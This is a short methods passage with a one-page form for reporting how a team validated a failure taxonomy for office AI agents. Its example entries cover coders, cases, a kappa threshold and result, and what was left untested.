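### A form for reporting a validation

A reader should be able to tell from one page what a team tested. Here is a form with entries for one of the invented categories:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy and version | Office agent failures, version 1.2 |
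| Intended use | Counting incidents within one company |
| Claim tested | Outside coders apply "repeating a finished step" consistently |
| Cases | 200 logs, drawn at random from three products; none used to write the definitions |
| People | Two support engineers who had no part in writing the taxonomy; two hours of practice |
| Threshold, and when the team set it | Kappa of at least 0.7; set before coding began |
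| Result | Both coders said yes to 40 logs and no to 150, and they disagreed on 10; kappa 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Changes after the result | None |
| Disagreements | All 10 logs published, with both coders' reasons |
| Not tested | Whether the category has one cause; whether the taxonomy covers all failures; other companies' products; press reports; whether using the taxonomy reduces failures |
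| When to test again | A new kind of agent, 16 or more misfits in a quarter, or a year from now |
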